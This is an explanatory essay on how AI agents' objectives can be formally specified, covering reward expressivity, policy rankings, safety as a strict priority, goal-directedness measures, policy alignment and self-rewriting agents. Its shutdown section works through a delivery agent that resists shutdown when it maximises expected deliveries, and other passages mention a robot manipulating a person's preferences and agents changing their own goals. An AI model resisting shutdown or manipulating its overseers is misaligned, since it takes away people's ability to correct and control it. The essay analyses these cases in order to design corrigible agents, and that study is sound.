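| An ordering of trajectories | Watering a greenhouse bed once in two days is better than watering it twice or never |

Rewards on states can't express the ordering of policies for the same reason they can't express the set, although rewarding the robot for keeping left would be enough to rank the correct policy first. The watering example assumes that the state doesn't record whether the bed has already been watered, so the two trajectories with one watering have the same combined return as the other two.

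In an environment with only one state, designers can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore restates the result too strongly, as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that rewards cannot express.

Inexpressible tasks are common. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. To test a set, they calculated how often each acceptable policy would take each action in each state. They did the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. They then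 used a standard optimisation method to find rewards that separate the two groups, or to establish that none exist. Checking only these unacceptable policies is enough, because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved one state at a time.

Rewards cannot express the preference in another of their examples, for a different reason. Suppose corridor 2 is locked and the robot never enters it. A designer might still prefer a policy that would keep left there to one that would keep right, but both policies collect the same rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) avoids such cases by defining a preference for one policy over another as always preferring, after some point in time, the distribution of outcomes it produces. Under this definition, policies with the same outcomes tie.

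This is reasonable in a Markov decision process, where the environment responds only to what the agent does, but it would be a mistake in the counterfactual mugging, where Omega pays according to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. So the standard model leaves out the cases that led Dai to rank whole policies.

### What memory can repair

The robot's task is easy to specify if rewards can depend on the previous step. Designers could give a reward of 1 whenever the robot is on the same side as it was one step earlier, and 0 otherwise. Rewards on states couldn't do this because the state didn't include the side the robot last used.

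*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* identifies the assumption that such tasks break. According to Abel and Ho, its main theorem is that a preference over policies comes from Markov rewards exactly when it meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The four are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth limits how much one step can affect the value of the next. With γ = ½, it requires these two gambles to be equally good:

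- a 2/3 chance of "left, then left" and a 1/3 chance of "right" alone
- a 2/3 chance of "left, then right" and a 1/3 chance of "left" alone

People who only want the robot to be consistent will prefer the first gamble, since the second will probably make it change sides.

How much memory an agent needs depends on its preferences. For agents that plan over a fixed number of steps, *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a procedure for finding the smallest amount that still allows step-by-step evaluation. The procedure merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and both conditions still hold after any next step added to both. If the robot's preferences depend only on how often it changes sides from now on, it needs to remember only the side it last used.

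Haskell also examines when this memory separates into a belief part, which affects how the agent predicts and evaluates risks, and a taste part, which affects what it currently enjoys and how patient it is. The separation requires extra conditions. Without them, a single memory of past events can affect both, so a theorist can't assign it to beliefs or to tastes alone.

Another remedy uses two reward functions and no memory. The first deducts one point for keeping left in corridor 1 and one for keeping right in corridor 2. The second deducts points for the opposite choices. The designers adjust for discounting so that both corridors count equally, and accept a policy if it loses no more than one point under each function. Keeping to one side loses one point under each, while changing sides loses two points under one of them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) generalises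 this to any set of policies that don't choose at random, although no number of reward functions can separate policies that differ only in places the robot never goes. The designers would also accept a robot that tosses a coin in each corridor, because it loses one point on average under each function, even though it often changes sides.

The corridor example therefore counts against rewards that each depend on a single step, not against state-based preferences in general. A world state or outcome can include everything that happens, and a person who ranks complete trajectories can put the consistent ones first.

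Memory doesn't help the agent who wanted different fruit in different possible worlds, although her table has the same structure as the robot's. The robot visits both corridors in a single trajectory, but no trajectory includes both heads and tails.

### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 methods of specifying an objective. One method is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ranking that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each method paired with itself.

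The comparison covers whole rankings, not just the policies at the top, because training often stops before an agent finds the best policy. An objective that also ranks the others correctly is more likely to guide the agent toward better policies. The table shows seven of the methods.

| What designers specify | What determines a policy's rank | A ranking it can't produce |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | Expected discounted total | Same side in both corridors above changing sides |
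| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step in the limit | Any that depends only on early steps |
| A formula in temporal logic | Probability that the formula is true of the trajectory | A strict order of three policies when nothing is random |
| A number for each trajectory | Expected value of that number | "At least 50% likely", with no preference for more |
| A number for each distribution of trajectories | That number | Any that depends on states the agent never reaches |
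| A number for each policy | That number | Some strict orders of priority |
| A ranking of policies | The ranking itself | None |

From "a number for each trajectory" downwards, each method can produce every ranking that the methods above it can. This doesn't always hold near the top of the table, where formulas and discounted rewards can each produce rankings that the other can't. Under the formula "always keep left", a robot that keeps right on 1% of its steps will eventually break the rule, so its probability of success is 0, the same as for a robot that keeps right half the time. A robot that never keeps right scores 1. Discounted rewards can't reproduce this jump from 0 to 1, because a tiny change to a policy makes only a tiny change to its value. But a formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so when nothing is random it can sort policies into only two groups, while discounted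 rewards can sort them into more.

Averaging scores over trajectories can't express the threshold in the fourth row. Suppose a designer wants a parcel to arrive with a probability of at least 50% and is indifferent between probabilities above that. If 60% ranks above 40%, arriving must have a higher average score than not arriving, so 70% also ranks above 60%. To express the threshold, the designer has to score the whole distribution of trajectories.

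If there are finitely many policies, numbering them in order can express any ranking. If there are infinitely many, as when the agent can choose actions with any probability, numbers may not be enough. Suppose designers rank policies by safety and use speed only to break ties. Each level of safety would need its own interval of numbers to fit all the speeds. There are more possible levels of safety than there are separate intervals on a line, so no assignment of numbers can express this ranking.

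A ranking of policies can express any objective by definition, which critics regard as a weakness. It is also hard to use. An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, but a Markov reward function needs at most 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. With Markov rewards, an algorithm can calculate a state's value from the values of the states that may follow it, without comparing policies one by one. One of the more expressive methods combines the expected totals of several reward functions, but in this environment it could need 400 reward functions to express everything it can.

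Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general, but they didn't measure the trade-off between expressiveness and practicality. There is no single best choice among the less expressive methods either, since five of them, including long-run averages and temporal logic, can each produce a ranking the other four can't.

Abel and Ho suggest thinking of rewards as sentences whose meaning is a preference over policies. On this view, two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking of policies. They give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself for each day she improves on the day before. If slower days carry no penalty, her best policy is to slow down and improve again indefinitely.

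Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to prevent this. Their method gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), such as the runner's current speed, and adds a reward of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s*′. Over an endless run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same while the runner is rewarded more often.

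This suggests that rankings are useful for analysis, because they show when two reward functions amount to the same objective. But Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start from rewards or from preferences.

### When no policy is best at every moment

A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many policies always has at least one top policy, but an agent with such a ranking may still want to change course later. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) call a policy optimal only if it leads to the best available distribution of trajectories from every history that could occur. They proved that a complete and transitive ranking of these distributions doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

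In their counterexample, a light starts out green. The agent presses a button or leaves it alone, and the light is then green or red with equal probability. The agent then has one more chance to press. The start is quiet if the agent left the button alone and the light stayed green. The score of a distribution over trajectories is the expected number of presses if a quiet start is certain under that distribution, and minus that number otherwise.

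At the beginning, no policy makes a quiet start certain, because the light may turn red. The best policy is therefore never to press, which scores 0. Once a quiet start has happened, it is certain, so pressing scores 1 and not pressing scores 0. Any policy that is best at the beginning is therefore no longer best after a quiet start.

An updateless agent could handle this case by choosing "never press" at the beginning and sticking to it, whereas an updateful agent with the same preferences would press after a quiet start. So the theorem doesn't show that the agent's initial ranking has no best policy. A ranking can lack a best policy, but only if there are infinitely many policies. For example, if an agent wants the probability of pressing to be as high as possible without reaching 1, there is always a better policy with a probability closer to 1.

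Colaço Carr and colleagues ensure that optimal policies exist by adding a condition they call consistency. If distribution B is at least as good as distribution A, then B mixed with a third distribution C must be at least as good as A mixed with C in the same proportions. The light example breaks this rule because one press is better than none after a quiet start, but adding any chance of a trajectory without a quiet start reverses the order.

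Consistency lets the agent find an optimal policy by working backwards, because it ensures that a better continuation after one observation never makes the whole plan worse. The agent picks the best last action for each history, then the best action before that, and so on. The resulting policy doesn't need to choose at random.

Consistency is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which also requires the reverse: if a mixture with B is at least as good as the same mixture with A, then B must be at least as good as A. Suppose designers consider any chance of a fire unacceptable. They rank plans without that chance by expected deliveries, and put all other plans below them, ranking those only by how likely a fire is. Two deliveries are better than one when there is no chance of fire, but if both plans carry the same 1% chance, they tie. The tie violates independence but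 not consistency. An optimal policy therefore exists, even though no reward function can produce this ranking, including one that uses the whole history.

### Safety as a strict priority

The fire example also violates continuity, the axiom that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. In that example, no gamble that includes a fire can be as good as a safe plan. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences without continuity still have an expected utility, but it may be a list of numbers instead of a single number. The list with the higher first number is better, and later numbers matter only if all the earlier ones are tied.

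*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends Hausner's theorem to agents that act over many steps. If the past doesn't affect preferences about the future, each step has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount factor. The paper also gives a condition under which two numbers are enough. One outcome must be so bad that even the smallest chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. The first number then represents the probability of safety, and the second represents ordinary rewards.

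An agent with these preferences would choose a plan that makes one delivery with a 1% risk of fire over a plan that makes a thousand deliveries with a 1.1% risk. When the risks are equal, it chooses the plan with more deliveries, unlike the designers who cared only about the chance of fire. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such strict priorities suit only goals that people are unwilling to trade off. Two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the number of deliveries might hardly ever affect the choice.

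They proved that many of these problems still have an optimal policy that depends only on the present state and never chooses at random. The same policy is best from every starting state. If designers instead maximise deliveries subject to a limit on risk, the best policy may have to choose at random and may depend on where the agent starts.

Their proof assumes that every number in the list is discounted, but their formula for safety doesn't discount the probability of staying safe. Colaço Carr and colleagues' theorem fills this gap for tasks with a fixed number of steps, although its optimal policy may depend on the history.

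### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Preferences over trajectories can express more than rewards for single steps but less than rankings of whole policies. They can depend on everything that happens, but not on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. They can also leave some pairs of trajectories unranked, which designers might use to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down.

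One proposal is to train an agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, meaning the time before shutdown. The agent prefers one trajectory to another if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it picks at random. Suppose the agent prefers three deliveries before an early shutdown to two deliveries before an early shutdown, but has no preference between either of these and five deliveries before a late one. Neither scores nor a complete ranking can represent this pattern, because the late trajectory would have to tie with both early ones, even though the agent prefers one of them to the other.

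A Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't choose at random, so an agent in a fully visible environment doesn't need to vary its choices to maximize reward. Designers can train an agent to vary them by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and hiding the agent's earlier choices from it. This method has worked on simple agents.

Outside training, an agent can rarely be sure how long it will run, so it chooses between gambles. Suppose it can either allow a shutdown or use some of its resources to resist.

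| | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 delivery (90% likely) | 3 deliveries (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 deliveries (10% likely) | 2 deliveries (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected deliveries resists shutdown. But suppose the agent also never gives anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. It then compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives one more delivery at both lengths, so the agent allows it, even though this makes an early end much more likely.

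This reasoning works only if resisting is no better in any column and worse in at least one. If a late shutdown after resisting would show that the agent was powerful enough to make ten deliveries, resisting would be better in the second column, and the rule would no longer settle the choice. An agent that gave the two lengths fixed, equal weights would then resist, because resisting would average 5 deliveries instead of 2. Supporters of the approach expect such cases to cause little trouble, partly because succeeding with only a little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore have reason to resist only a little, and would probably fail.

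## What is lost when only the ranking is kept

A ranking of policies can express any objective that the other methods can. But because it is so general, someone who knows only an agent's ranking may be unable to predict its behaviour, guess what it would want in a new environment, or tell whether it is mistaken about anything. Defenders of the ranking can recover much of this information, usually by ranking more things or by allowing only certain kinds of ranking.

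### A description that fits every agent

Knowing only that an agent follows the top policy in its ranking doesn't help predict what it will do, because every policy is at the top of some ranking. Even a greenhouse controller that waters when its sensor reads "damp" and stays shut when it reads "dry" fits a ranking that puts that policy first.

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, made the same point about utility functions. He was answering an argument that a very capable AI would avoid exploitable mistakes, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue some goal in a way that could be dangerous. Shah's answer is a construction that works for any policy. Let *h* be a history and *a* an action, and define

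U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

For any policy, we can define a reward of 1 for each step where the agent follows it and a smaller reward for any other step, so that following the policy maximises the total. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises a utility function, and so does a program that always picks the option starting with the letter "A", though neither seems to be pursuing anything.

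A ranking normally gets its content from the choices an agent makes from different sets of options. If someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no transitive ranking fits her choices. Choices can't be tested this way when the things ranked are whole histories or policies. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an airline boasting that it has tricked a customer into paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home. The customer isn't worried, because she wanted a trip to Paris. A complete policy covers what the agent would do with every set of options it might meet, so the agent reveals only one choice of policy, and one choice can't form a cycle.

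Requiring preferences to be about momentary world states would restore the lost content, but it would also exclude ordinary wishes, such as wanting a delivery robot to keep to one side.

A more promising reply is that a ranking is informative if it has a short description. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) proposes that a system pursues goals if the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as maximising something. The easiest way to predict a chess program, for example, is to ask which move would help it win. But a program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the twitching robot just as well as one that models the whole world and picks the twitch that scores highest on Shah's utility function, and it would be shorter. A commenter objected that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by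 treating them as wanting things, and that this is no reason to fear a laptop.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a number. In its example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. The hypothesis is that the mouse wants cheese but may not be very good at getting it, so it moves towards the cheese with some probability, set to the value that best predicts its moves. The score is the average log probability of the mouse's actual moves under this hypothesis, minus the same figure for random guessing.

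A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time gets 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. The same method gives these results for other mice:

| What the mouse does | Score for wanting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always moves left | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0.69 |

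The last mouse scores as high as the first because its record is just as unlikely to be an accident. The mouse that always moves left is perfectly predictable, but the cheese doesn't help predict its moves. If the researchers also allowed "moving left" as a goal, that mouse would score 0.69 too. The measure therefore avoids Shah's problem only if someone limits the possible goals beforehand.

Comparing random rankings with random rewards shows how much such limits matter. If every ranking of policies is equally likely, every policy is equally likely to come first, and the prediction is no better than if the agent had no ranking. Random rewards make some policies more likely to come first than others. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always choose to stay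 where it was. They put rewards on some of the moves, calculated the best policy for half of the environments, and picked a policy at random for the other half. Then they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The best clue was how often a policy stayed where it was, which policies that maximised a reward did less often. Those policies also kept more states within reach.

However, simplicity may support the claim that an agent has a goal without identifying the goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that when an observer splits a policy into a reward function and a method of planning, favouring simple explanations isn't enough to distinguish the true split from others that would lead to very bad results if someone acted on them. For example, a person who skilfully pursues what she wants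 behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always picks the worst plan for getting it, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer also needs assumptions about what counts as rational, which observation can't provide.

Grace has a different objection to Shah's argument, that it looks only at behaviour. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. An agent with conflicting preferences may likewise have a motive to change itself, even if some utility function fits everything it has done so far. Grace thinks such changes will tend to make agents pursue goals more forcefully, but she doesn't know how strong the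 tendency is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. If preferences are only a ranking of policies, nothing behind the behaviour can be in conflict, so we can't make this kind of prediction.

### Ten sensors and a desert

Suppose the greenhouse controller has ten sensors instead of one, and each reads "dry" or "damp". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of readings. The controller can open the valve or keep it shut after each combination, so it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. Writing down one policy takes 1,024 bits. Writing down a ranking of all the policies takes about 2¹⁰³⁴ bits if the ranking has no pattern, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

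If the sensors make mistakes independently, and equally often on dry and damp soil, the designers can generate such a ranking from 15 numbers: the starting probability that the bed is dry, the reliability of each of the ten sensors, and the four utilities. With the original utilities, watering is worthwhile if the chance of dry soil is above 2/7, or about 29%. If every sensor is right 80% of the time and dry and damp soil start out equally likely, the chance of dry soil is 50% after five "dry" readings out of ten and about 6% after four. So the best policy is to water if at least five sensors read "dry".

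A defender can say that this is a fact about notation. The agent's preferences may really be an enormous ranking, even if people use 15 numbers to refer to it. That seems fair, but unlike the ranking, the 15 numbers can also produce a new ranking when circumstances change.

If the designers install the one-sensor controller in a desert, where 90% of beds are dry, they change the starting probability and calculate again.

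| Policy | Original greenhouse | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sensor | 8.6 | 8.12 |
| Always water | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Never water | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Defy the sensor | 4.4 | 2.48 |

The top two policies swap places, and so do the bottom two. Someone with only the original order could not have worked this out. If the desert sensor can also read "fault", the old ranking is even less useful. The new policies must include an action for that reading, so none of them appear in the old ranking.

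Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, often give this as a reason to look for rewards instead of copying the policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell calling the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" way to define a task. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a reward function is still a useful starting point if the new problem has a few extra states, but even a different level of noise can cause problems for a policy.

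A defender's best answer is to rank broader policies from the start, ones that also cover histories with evidence of being in a desert. The ranking then already contains the right behaviour for the desert. But someone has to decide in advance where each policy belongs in the ranking, for every environment the controller might ever meet, and the obvious way to do that is with probabilities and utilities.

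### Whether a caring weight can be wrong

The two greenhouse controllers rank all 256 acts the same way, but they would respond differently to news. The first trusts its sensor, while the second thinks the sensor is uninformative but cares more about beds whose readings are right. An engineer tells both that a fault has made the readings random. For the first controller, following the sensor is now worth only 6.5, so it switches to always watering, which is still worth 8. The second has learned nothing new, so it keeps following the sensor.

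Suppose the engineer had instead checked 1,000 old readings and found 800 correct. If the controllers' probabilities are beliefs, the first controller was right about the sensor and the second was wrong. If the probabilities are caring weights, neither controller was wrong, because a caring weight isn't a claim about the sensor.

This matters because people can test and improve their beliefs. Karnofsky's *Bayesian Mindset* describes forecasters who aim for calibration, so that things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Most people start out badly overconfident but improve quickly with training. One could score caring weights in the same way, but a bad score would give an agent no reason to change them unless it wanted a good score.

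Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) has a starker example. An agent wants to maximise love and can't assign any utility to a universe in which love isn't real, so it seems to ignore all evidence for such a universe. We could describe the agent as almost certain that love is real, or as not caring what happens if it isn't. Both descriptions fit everything the agent does, but only the first implies that it could be mistaken.

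An agent with a policy ranking can still learn. Demski points out that updateless agents act most of the time as if they had updated. The controller's policy could have a separate entry for every possible test result and rely on the sensor less after bad ones. But the ranking provides no standard for judging those entries. A policy of trusting the sensor more each time it fails a test is also at the top of some ranking. Someone who thinks the agent has only a ranking can call that ranking unusual, or say they wouldn't want to rely on the agent, but they can't say it has made a mistake, whereas someone who thinks it also has beliefs can say it misreads the evidence.

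### The winning lottery numbers

*Policy Alignment* asks what a robot should do for a person if beliefs and values can't be separated. Demski assumes that the person has a probability function P and a utility function U, and that the robot has some evidence *e*. One approach, value learning, is for the robot to learn U and maximise it using its own probabilities. Demski's alternative, which he calls policy alignment, is for the robot to choose the action *a* with the highest value of

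Σ P(s | the robot does *a* when its evidence is *e*) · U(s)

where the sum runs over all world states *s*. This is the action the person would want from a robot with that evidence. The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation changes P and U but doesn't change which action comes first, so the robot never has to find out where the person's beliefs end and her values begin.

A commenter objected that the robot might know things the person doesn't. Suppose it has worked out the winning lottery numbers with a complex simulation and has no chance to explain. The person would rather it didn't waste her money on a ticket, but the commenter argued that it should surely buy one anyway.

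Demski replied that the person is judging the policy of buying a ticket whenever the robot reaches a conclusion like this, rather than the single purchase. If she thinks the robot's beliefs about lotteries are well calibrated, she will like the policy, and the robot will buy. If she thinks they aren't, she has no reason to want it to buy, and Demski sees no sense in building a robot that acts on beliefs its owners have good reason to distrust.

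She needs very little trust in the robot to approve an ordinary ticket. If the ticket costs £2 and the prize is £1 million, she should approve as long as she thinks the robot has at least a 1 in 500,000 chance of being right. If the robot wants to spend £10,000 of her savings to win the same prize, she needs to think that chance is at least 1%. The two approaches therefore lead to different decisions only when her trust is low compared with the stakes.

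The results do differ if the robot is right and she has no good reason to believe it, because a robot that uses its own beliefs then wins the money and one that uses hers doesn't. Demski counts a robot as aligned only if people have good grounds to trust it, and said that they might reasonably think even a robot with perfect beliefs was overconfident and want to shut it down. The commenter replied that this seemed to rule out buying the winning ticket. The commenter thought probabilities and utilities must differ, perhaps because new information changes probabilities but not (idealised) utilities.

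The commenter's intuition depends on the robot's belief being true, and Demski's reply depends on whether the robot is well calibrated. Both concern how the robot's beliefs compare with the facts, which a ranking alone doesn't show. The robot could follow the person's ranking without this information, but the person could hardly rank the robot's policies without asking how often it is right.

Dai raised what may be the central issue. If probabilities are objective, for instance because they measure how real each possible world is, he would want an AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they measure how much a person cares about each world, perhaps the AI should learn and use that person's probabilities. Demski replied that a policy chosen from the person's present standpoint could allow for her changing her mind, and might even include searching for arguments that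 would change it. He also said he accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely".

The less informed standpoint sometimes does better. In another of Demski's examples, Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the robot will take only half of the money, and otherwise puts in $10. The robot has known from the beginning, by a short proof, what Omega does. A value-learning robot treats the amount as settled, takes all of it, and gets $10. To a person who doesn't know the amount, taking half can look better, since a robot that does so gets $500. This is an argument for choosing policies before taking certain facts into account, but it doesn't show that there is no difference between a person's beliefs and her values.

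### Disagreements about facts and about values

Three people manage a greenhouse with one sensor. They agree that the soil is equally likely to be dry or damp, and they agree on the utility of every outcome except watering a damp bed.

| Manager | How often the sensor is right | Utility of watering a damp bed | Favourite policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 6 | Follow the sensor |
| Ben | 70% | 6 | Always water |
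| Cara | 80% | 8 | Always water |

Ben and Cara rank all four policies in the same order, but Ann needs to tell them apart because she disagrees with each for a different reason. With Ben's utility of 6, following the sensor is the best policy if the sensor is right more than about 71% of the time. With Cara's utility of 8, the threshold is about 83%. If a careful test shows that the sensor is right 80% of the time, Ben will agree with Ann, but Cara still won't.

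Ann and Ben could also bet. If Ben pays Ann £25 when the next reading is right and Ann pays him £75 when it is wrong, each expects to gain £5. No bet on the sensor would appeal to both Ann and Cara, because they agree about it. They will have to bargain, and might agree to run half of the beds each way.

The same goes for advice. If Ann respects Ben's judgement, his doubts about the sensor are a reason for her to trust it a little less, but Cara's preference for watering is not. If each of them tells her only "always water", she can't tell whether she is hearing evidence or someone's tastes.

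Karnofsky finds this confusion in a US House debate about a spending bill. A Democrat spoke of families in need, and a Republican said the bill would take wages from future generations. Karnofsky couldn't tell whether they disagreed about what the bill would do or about how much those results mattered. If each side stated its probabilities and values separately, listeners could check the probabilities against events and recognize the values as values. A politician could still disguise a difference in values as a difference in predictions, but would tend to build a poor forecasting record. Karnofsky presents this as an ideal and thinks putting numbers on values is the least practical part of it.

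A bare ranking also leaves out how much information is worth. Suppose Ben thinks the sensor is equally likely to be right 60% or 80% of the time, which gives his average of 70%. He could run a test to find out which. He will follow the sensor and expect 8.6 if the figure is 80%, or always water and expect 8.0 if it is 60%. On average he expects 8.3 with the test and 8.0 without it, so the test is worth 0.3 to him. Cara is certain that the figure is 80%, so the test is worth nothing to her. Ben and Cara rank the four policies identically, so their rankings don't show this difference.

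The commenter who raised the lottery example had another worry about policy alignment, which is a version of the same problem. A robot might explain a clever plan to a person until she approved of it. Her ranking would then have changed, and the robot would be serving preferences that it could manipulate. The robot has helped her if the conversation taught her something true about the plan, but it may have manipulated her if the conversation gave her new desires that happened to suit the plan. Her ranking could change in the same way in both cases.

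Defenders can again add policies to the ranking, such as "test the sensor, then follow it if it is right more than 75% of the time, and otherwise always water". Ben ranks this above "always water" if the test is cheap enough, and Cara ranks it below. If the ranking includes versions of this policy at many different prices, it can also show how much the test is worth to each of them. But Ben can use his probabilities and utilities to calculate the value of a test that nobody has thought of before, while a ranking gives that value only if it already includes policies that use the test.

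Even the larger ranking doesn't prove that Ben and Cara have different beliefs. To conclude that, an observer has to assume, as Savage's theorem does, that Ben values a watered bed equally whatever the test shows. Without this assumption, Ben might instead care more than Cara does about how the beds fare when the sensor turns out to be poor.

### When the added structure is beliefs again

One way to avoid that assumption is to find out what the agent does when it has other goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at achieving enough different goals, its policy determines the approximate probabilities that govern its environment.

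The method uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose someone wants to know how often a valve opens when the controller signals it. She tells the controller to press one of two buttons and then signal the valve 50 times. Pressing A succeeds if the valve opens at most *k* times, and pressing B succeeds if it opens more than *k* times. A competent controller presses the button with the better chance of success, so it presses B when *k* is low and A when *k* is high. If it switches at about *k* = 35, the valve opens about 35/50, or 70%, of the time.

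Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to *n* steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The method then estimates a true probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7, goals of up to 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. This limit shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error was still low and fell at about the predicted rate.

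The probabilities can also be inferred from the policy of an agent that chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to such agents, provided that δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. But the agent needs goals that take more than one step, because Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at bringing about what happens next, nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

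The result doesn't recover beliefs from a ranking alone, because the observer has to know which goal the agent is pursuing each time. Richens and colleagues describe a three-way relationship between policies, goals and world models. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model, and their own method derives the model from a policy and a goal. A policy alone isn't enough to determine both the goal and the model.

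The theorem concerns the real environment because it assumes that the agent succeeds there. If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs, the same method recovers the probabilities it acts on, including mistaken ones. Unlike caring weights, these probabilities can be wrong, because an observer can compare them with how often the valve really opens.

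This suggests when the added structure can again be treated as beliefs and values. If the designers change the crop, the controller's utilities should change but its estimate of the sensor's reliability should not, and if they change the sensor, the reverse should happen. When an agent's rankings for different crops and sensors follow this pattern, one part of the structure works like beliefs and another like values. A defender can still call both parts descriptions of the rankings, but can no longer swap one for the other freely.

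The agent need not store its beliefs explicitly, as a program might store a file of probabilities. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model of the world, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would pass the same test.

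## Models of agents that choose their own next policy

Every policy discussed so far stays in force for as long as the agent runs. An agent that can edit its own code also chooses, with each action, the policy that will select its next one. Everitt and colleagues modelled such agents mathematically to find out when they would want to change their policies or goals. This depends on the utility function an agent uses to judge the future and on whether it foresees how a rewrite would change its behaviour.

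### Actions that name the next policy

In the model, every action consists of a world action, such as opening the greenhouse valve, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The agent starts with a policy π₁, which picks a world action and names π₂. After the next observation, π₂ uses the history to pick a world action and name π₃, and so on. An agent that never rewrites itself names its current policy every time. Histories include the policy names the agent has chosen, along with its world actions and observations.

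The model uses names because an agent can't choose from every possible policy. Suppose the greenhouse controller has a list of names, each standing for a policy. We can define a contrary policy that isn't on the list. For each name *p*, consider the history in which the controller opened the valve, named *p* as its next policy and then read "dry". After that history, the contrary policy shuts the valve if the policy named *p* would open it, and opens it if that policy would shut it. The contrary policy therefore differs from every policy on the list. Giving it a name doesn't complete the list, because the new name creates new histories, and the same method then produces another policy without a name.

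Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting. Let |Π| be the number of policies. If every policy could be part of an action, there would be at least |Π| histories. A policy could respond to each history in at least two ways, so there would be at least 2^|Π| policies. This is impossible because 2^|Π| is larger than |Π|, even when |Π| is infinite.

Computer programs are a natural choice of names, so the only policies without names are those that no program computes. This does little harm in the model, because Everitt and colleagues also prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

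In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, and then takes the actions that are best under that function. This is nearly as flexible, because every policy is the best one under some utility function, as in Shah's construction for the twitching robot.

A utility function here gives each step a number between 0 and 1, based on the history so far, and the agent discounts each later step by a further factor of γ. The highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues assume that utility functions and beliefs both ignore the policy names in a history, so a rewrite is neither good nor bad in itself, and the environment responds only to world actions.

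### Three ways to judge a rewrite

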